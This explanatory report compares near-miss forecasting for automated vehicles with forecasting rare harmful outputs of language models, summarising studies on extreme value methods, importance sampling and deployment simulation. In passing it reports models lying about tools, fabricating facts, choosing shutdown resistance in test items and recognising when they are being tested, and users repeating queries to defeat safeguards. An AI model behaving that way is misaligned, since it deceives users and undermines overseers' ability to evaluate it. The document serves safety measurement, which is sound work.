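Developers can also learn from near-misses by replaying them in simulation without the human's help. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this for its early driving around Phoenix. Over about 6.1 million miles, mostly with a trained operator at the wheel, the cars had 18 contacts with vehicles, people or objects. Simulations indicated that there would have been 29 more contacts if the operators had not taken control.

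Replay raised the number of events from 18 to 47, which by the square-root rule narrows the uncertainty in the rate from about ±46% to about ±29%. The method also needs no assumption about a tail, because it determines the outcome of each near-miss individually, much as Davis and colleagues did for the five encounters in Minnesota. Its results do depend on how the simulated road users react. If simulated drivers avoid collisions more skilfully than real ones, the count will be too low. Once there is no operator in the car, there are also no interventions to replay.

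On a test track, engineers can repeat rare and difficult situations with the complete vehicle, including its real sensors and brakes. Åsljung regards such tests as a supplement to statistical evidence. They can show that a car handles a particular hazard, but not how often it will meet that hazard on the road. Engineers also find it difficult to identify the worst situations for an automated vehicle, so passing the tests they choose does not guarantee that it can handle other situations.

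Outsiders have much less data than operators. The American crash reports that IIHS reviewed do not even include mileage. To check an extreme value estimate, a regulator would also need data that operators hold: the measured closeness of every near-miss, the exposure over which the near-misses occurred and the software version in use.

Large driverless fleets have now had enough crashes for a much better test than the TRUST-ME researchers could make. An analyst could choose the surrogate measure and threshold in advance, fit the curve to a fleet's near-misses from one quarter, and predict its crashes in the next. Because the near-misses and crashes would come from the same vehicles on the same streets, the test would not need national averages or trained test drivers. The analyst would have to count only the types of crash that the measure can predict. Waymo's published totals, for example,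 include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo vehicle, and a BTN for the vehicle ahead cannot predict those.

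## What does the road-safety record teach about forecasting rare AI behaviour?

Companies that develop language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face much the same problem as developers of automated vehicles. They can test a new model on thousands of queries before release, but users may then send it billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful reply, then by the 3/m rule the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At a million queries a day, even a rate of one in a million would mean one harmful reply a day on average.

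Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme value theory to forecasting rare AI behaviour. Most of the group worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. We have much less evidence for judging such forecasts than for judging road-crash forecasts. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as in its infancy.

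### From driving to language models

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the behaviour in question its elicitation probability, and use it as their surrogate measure. The other parts of the road method have rough counterparts too:

| Driving | Language model | Where the match is loose |
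|---|---|---|
| Crash | Harmful reply or action | Vehicles either touch or they don't, but somebody has to judge whether a reply is harmful |
| Exposure | Number of queries | Users differ, and one person can repeat a query until it works |
| Near-miss | Query that got a safe reply but could have got a harmful one | An analyst can run the same query again |
| Surrogate measure | Elicitation probability | It is a chance of failure, not a distance from failure |
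| Crash boundary | A chosen probability, such as 50% | Queries far below it can still produce harmful replies |

A TTC of one second measures how close two cars came, but an analyst still has to find out how often such encounters end in a crash. An elicitation probability of 1% is itself a chance of failure, so an analyst can forecast the number of harmful replies by adding up the probabilities, without choosing a boundary. Even with a probability of 0.1% each, a thousand queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. The analyst needs a boundary only for other questions, such as how many queries will produce the behaviour more often than not.

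Exposure is the weakest parallel between road safety and AI. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that the tasks people give a model vary between users and over time. A failure rate measured among one company's customers may therefore be wrong for another's, even if both companies use the same model.

Many safety tests also record failures without measuring how close the other runs came to failing. In August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. This is a count of near-misses without the measure of closeness that extreme value theory needs to extrapolate to rarer events.

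### Extending a line from ten queries

Jones and colleagues make a forecast in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

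Suppose that one test query in 100 scores above −1.9, a probability of 0.12%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, a probability of 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.4 to the highest score. One query in 100,000 should score above −0.7, a probability of 13%. The line reaches a score of 0.37, a probability of 50%, at about one query in 46 million.

The straight line amounts to assuming a shape parameter of zero, which road researchers usually estimate from the data. Jones and colleagues justify it partly by analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink predictably as developers add computing power. They also suggest that future forecasters test which type of tail fits. The next table shows how much the assumption matters. All three curves have the same value and scale at one query in 100:

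| Shape | Probability that 1 query in 1,000 exceeds | Probability that 1 query in 100,000 exceeds | Queries with at least a 50% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9% | 6% | None |
| 0 (assumed) | 1.1% | 13% | 1 in 46 million |
| +0.1 | 1.4% | 31% | 1 in 420,000 |

Ten scores are far too few to distinguish these shapes. Even a check on 100,000 queries would not distinguish them if any forecast within a factor of ten passed, because 13% is within a factor of ten of both 6% and 31%. But over a billion queries, the forecasts range from zero to about 2,400 such queries.

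### How Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts

In their main check, Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models, and the versions of both from before safety training, on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which stood in for real use. They made a forecast from each test set and compared it with the result from the larger set.

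The researchers mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one prewritten harmful sentence, or a keyword from it, because sampling thousands of replies to every query would have taken too much computation. In a separate check, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company uses to set up a model for its own service. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown.

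They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest ten. The table converts their average errors, which they measured in powers of ten, into factors:

| Forecast | Typical error, ten highest scores | Typical error, all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a keyword probability not exceeded in testing | 6 times | 4,500 times |
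| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in 10,000 to 500,000 replies | 19 times | 330 times |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned answer the likelier one | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The simpler method's poor results support a lesson from road safety that ordinary cases are a bad guide to extreme ones. The second row is the closest to a crash forecast because its events were too rare to appear in the test set. An average error of a factor of six is useful when the alternative is to report zero. The tiny error in the fourth row is less impressive because many of those probabilities were already high and none can exceed 1, so a forecast cannot be far off in either direction.

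The errors averaged in the first row vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 2,500. In most of those cases both the forecast and the actual probability were very small, so the error would have mattered little for a single query but could matter a great deal over a billion.

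The method underestimated the probability in 34% of the forecasts in the first row, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Overestimating is usually safer than underestimating. However, in a related experiment, Jones and colleagues found that their overestimates grew the further ahead they forecast.

A smaller check used 100 to 500 sampled replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted the keyword anywhere in the reply. The method's forecast of the highest probability was typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the highest probability would not rise above its value in the test set. When it did rise from below 50% to above 50%, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

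This is a better test than most of those on roads, because Jones and colleagues kept the larger sets out of the fit and knew the right answer for each. But it only shows what happens when a model receives more queries from the same source. They say they did not study changes in the kind of query, and that real attackers may adapt to the model. They also did not apply a forecast from one version of a model to the next. They think forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to 90,000 is a factor of 90, and going from 1,000 to a billion is a factor of a million.

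A forecast can also fail without any change in users. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that this method typically predicts too many failures, but can predict too few if the test set happens to miss a rare type of query that often causes failures. The 100-car study had the same kind of gap, because no near-miss in stop-and-start traffic had usable radar data.

### Measuring small probabilities directly

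Other researchers try to measure rare failures without extending a curve. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often small models choose a particular word or word fragment. It compares importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for the search, with extrapolation from the model's internal scores. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling.

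Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, extended importance sampling to whole replies. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled replies from the altered version, and gave each harmful reply a weight equal to

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If 10% of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, the original's failure rate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the altered model would then include about 50 harmful ones, while the same number from the original would probably include none. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query, though even 10,000 samples are too few to provide a good check for the rarest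 failures.

Angell and colleagues then took 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and applied extreme value theory to a random sample of 30% of these 7,725 queries to predict the worst results among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easier than it sounds. If they split the rewordings individually, nearly every request in the remaining queries also had rewordings in the sample. There were also little more than twice as many remaining queries as sampled ones, so they did not have to extrapolate far.

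*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates sampling on questions that a model is likely to get wrong. It reports a relative standard error of about 1% for error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. Random sampling would need to find about 10,000 errors to be that precise, which would take about 100 million questions at an error rate of 0.01%.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used subset simulation, the method Åsljung tested on simulated traffic. They measured the length or repetitiveness of each reply and changed the prompts in small steps to make the replies longer or more repetitive. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internal workings. But a mathematical formula generated their prompts, and they warn that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real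 use.

### Forecasts compared with real use

The closest counterpart to a comparison with police records comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. Another model graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same grading model examined real conversations with it.

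This method counts failures instead of extrapolating to them, so it does not test extreme value theory. It does test whether results from before a release carry over to real users. The next table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Rate with the previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
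| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Some forecasts were almost exact, while the worst was too low by a factor of 21. Over three releases, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but most of that may reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. But the simulation came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

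To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. A realistic simulation would have reproduced the actual rates. This one did not, and differences between the simulated and real settings accounted for most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than predict what users will ask.

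Outside researchers rarely have access to recent private conversations, just as regulators lack operators' near-miss data. OpenAI therefore also tried about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Williams and colleagues report that the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations.

### Tests for an AI forecast

The road-safety record suggests six tests for forecasts of rare AI failures. The most important is to compare the forecast with actual failures. A good fit to the test queries is not enough, as the three curves with different shapes show. Before release, a developer could state how many harmful replies it expects in the first month, then count them after release. It should choose a category with enough expected failures that the count would reveal a wrong forecast, since many Indiana estimates passed only because the Poisson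 intervals were wide. The forecast should also predict the count better than the previous model's failure rate does.

The developer must decide in advance how to score the result. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the best method can depend on whether underestimates count for more than overestimates. One common score, for an estimate p and a true probability q, is

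q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

Lower scores are better on this measure. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite score, so Parulekar and Liu propose a version that stays finite. Six of the 12 Indiana estimates would have had infinite scores on the original measure.

Developers should also fix the threshold before they see the outcome. For an AI forecast, this includes the number of top scores to fit and the point at which a reply counts as harmful. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, still without having looked at the results. After looking, they found an error in one of the comparison methods. Correcting it reduced the number of categories in which their own method did better from eight of nine to six. Because they had registered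 the earlier versions, readers can see how much the correction mattered.

Each type of failure needs its own forecast, because a common type can hide a rare one. Jones and colleagues forecast each of their 19 substances separately, but even a narrow category can contain different failures. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* proposes estimating rare failures by mixing a model with another in which they are common. A commenter gives the example of a model that sometimes calls people buffoons. If the other model uses "numbskull" instead, mixing the two makes only that word more common, so the extrapolation misses the original model's usual insult and gives too low a rate.

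A second measure can expose such problems, as BTN exposed those of TTC in the TRUST-ME field test. Angell and colleagues criticise Jones and colleagues for relying on the probability of a prewritten sentence, since a model can give the same dangerous information in other words. A forecaster could repeat the calculation using sampled replies scored by a separate grader. If the two forecasts differ by a factor of 100, at least one is badly wrong, although agreement would not prove that either is right.

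Forecasters should then check for failures that their grader misses. An automated vehicle's log omits objects that its sensors didn't detect, and an AI grader can similarly pass a harmful reply that looks harmless. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a harm that the graders always missed would be absent from both the forecast and the rate measured after release, and the two would still agree. People could read a sample of the replies that the grader passed, but the sample would have to be large. If they read 3,000 replies and found no harmful ones, the rate of missed harm could still be 100 per 100,000, which is higher than most rates in the GPT-5.4 table.

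False alarms also matter. Angell and colleagues found that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. But a grader that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

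Finally, a developer should make a new forecast after each model update. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of lying about tools roughly tripled and the rate of extremist content rose about fivefold. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt. A forecast may need replacing even if the underlying model stays the same.

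### Where AI is easier and where it is harder

AI developers can collect much better validation data than road researchers can. Researchers cannot repeat a near-miss with the same drivers to see how often it ends in a crash, but a developer can send a model the same query 10,000 times or calculate the probability of a given reply without sampling. An analyst can therefore measure how often a language model fails in each situation, which partly answers the objection that near-misses include only successful evasions.

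Replay is harder for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, editing files and using websites. One task can involve hundreds of actions, and each may change what happens next. Letting an untested model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the systems' responses. At first, a model acting as judge labelled the simulated version as the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. After they gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code and other information, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

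A time to collision (TTC) of zero means physical contact, and two nearly identical encounters on the road have nearly the same TTC. A model's score has no similar link to harm, and no amount of replay can supply one. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the chance of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A test set could include the first wording but not the second.

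Some users also search for the queries most likely to defeat a model's safeguards, whereas few drivers look for the situations most likely to cause a crash. If a query has a 1% chance of success, a user who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. If they share it, thousands of others may use it too. A query that made up one in ten million during testing could then become common within days, and the forecast would be wrong even if its curve was accurate for the mix of queries tested.

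Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that the rate of such recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

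Replaying real conversations gives a model few clues that it is being tested, but it can only reveal failures in situations that those conversations contain. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. Developers can write tests that put a model in rare situations, but models recognise those tests most easily.
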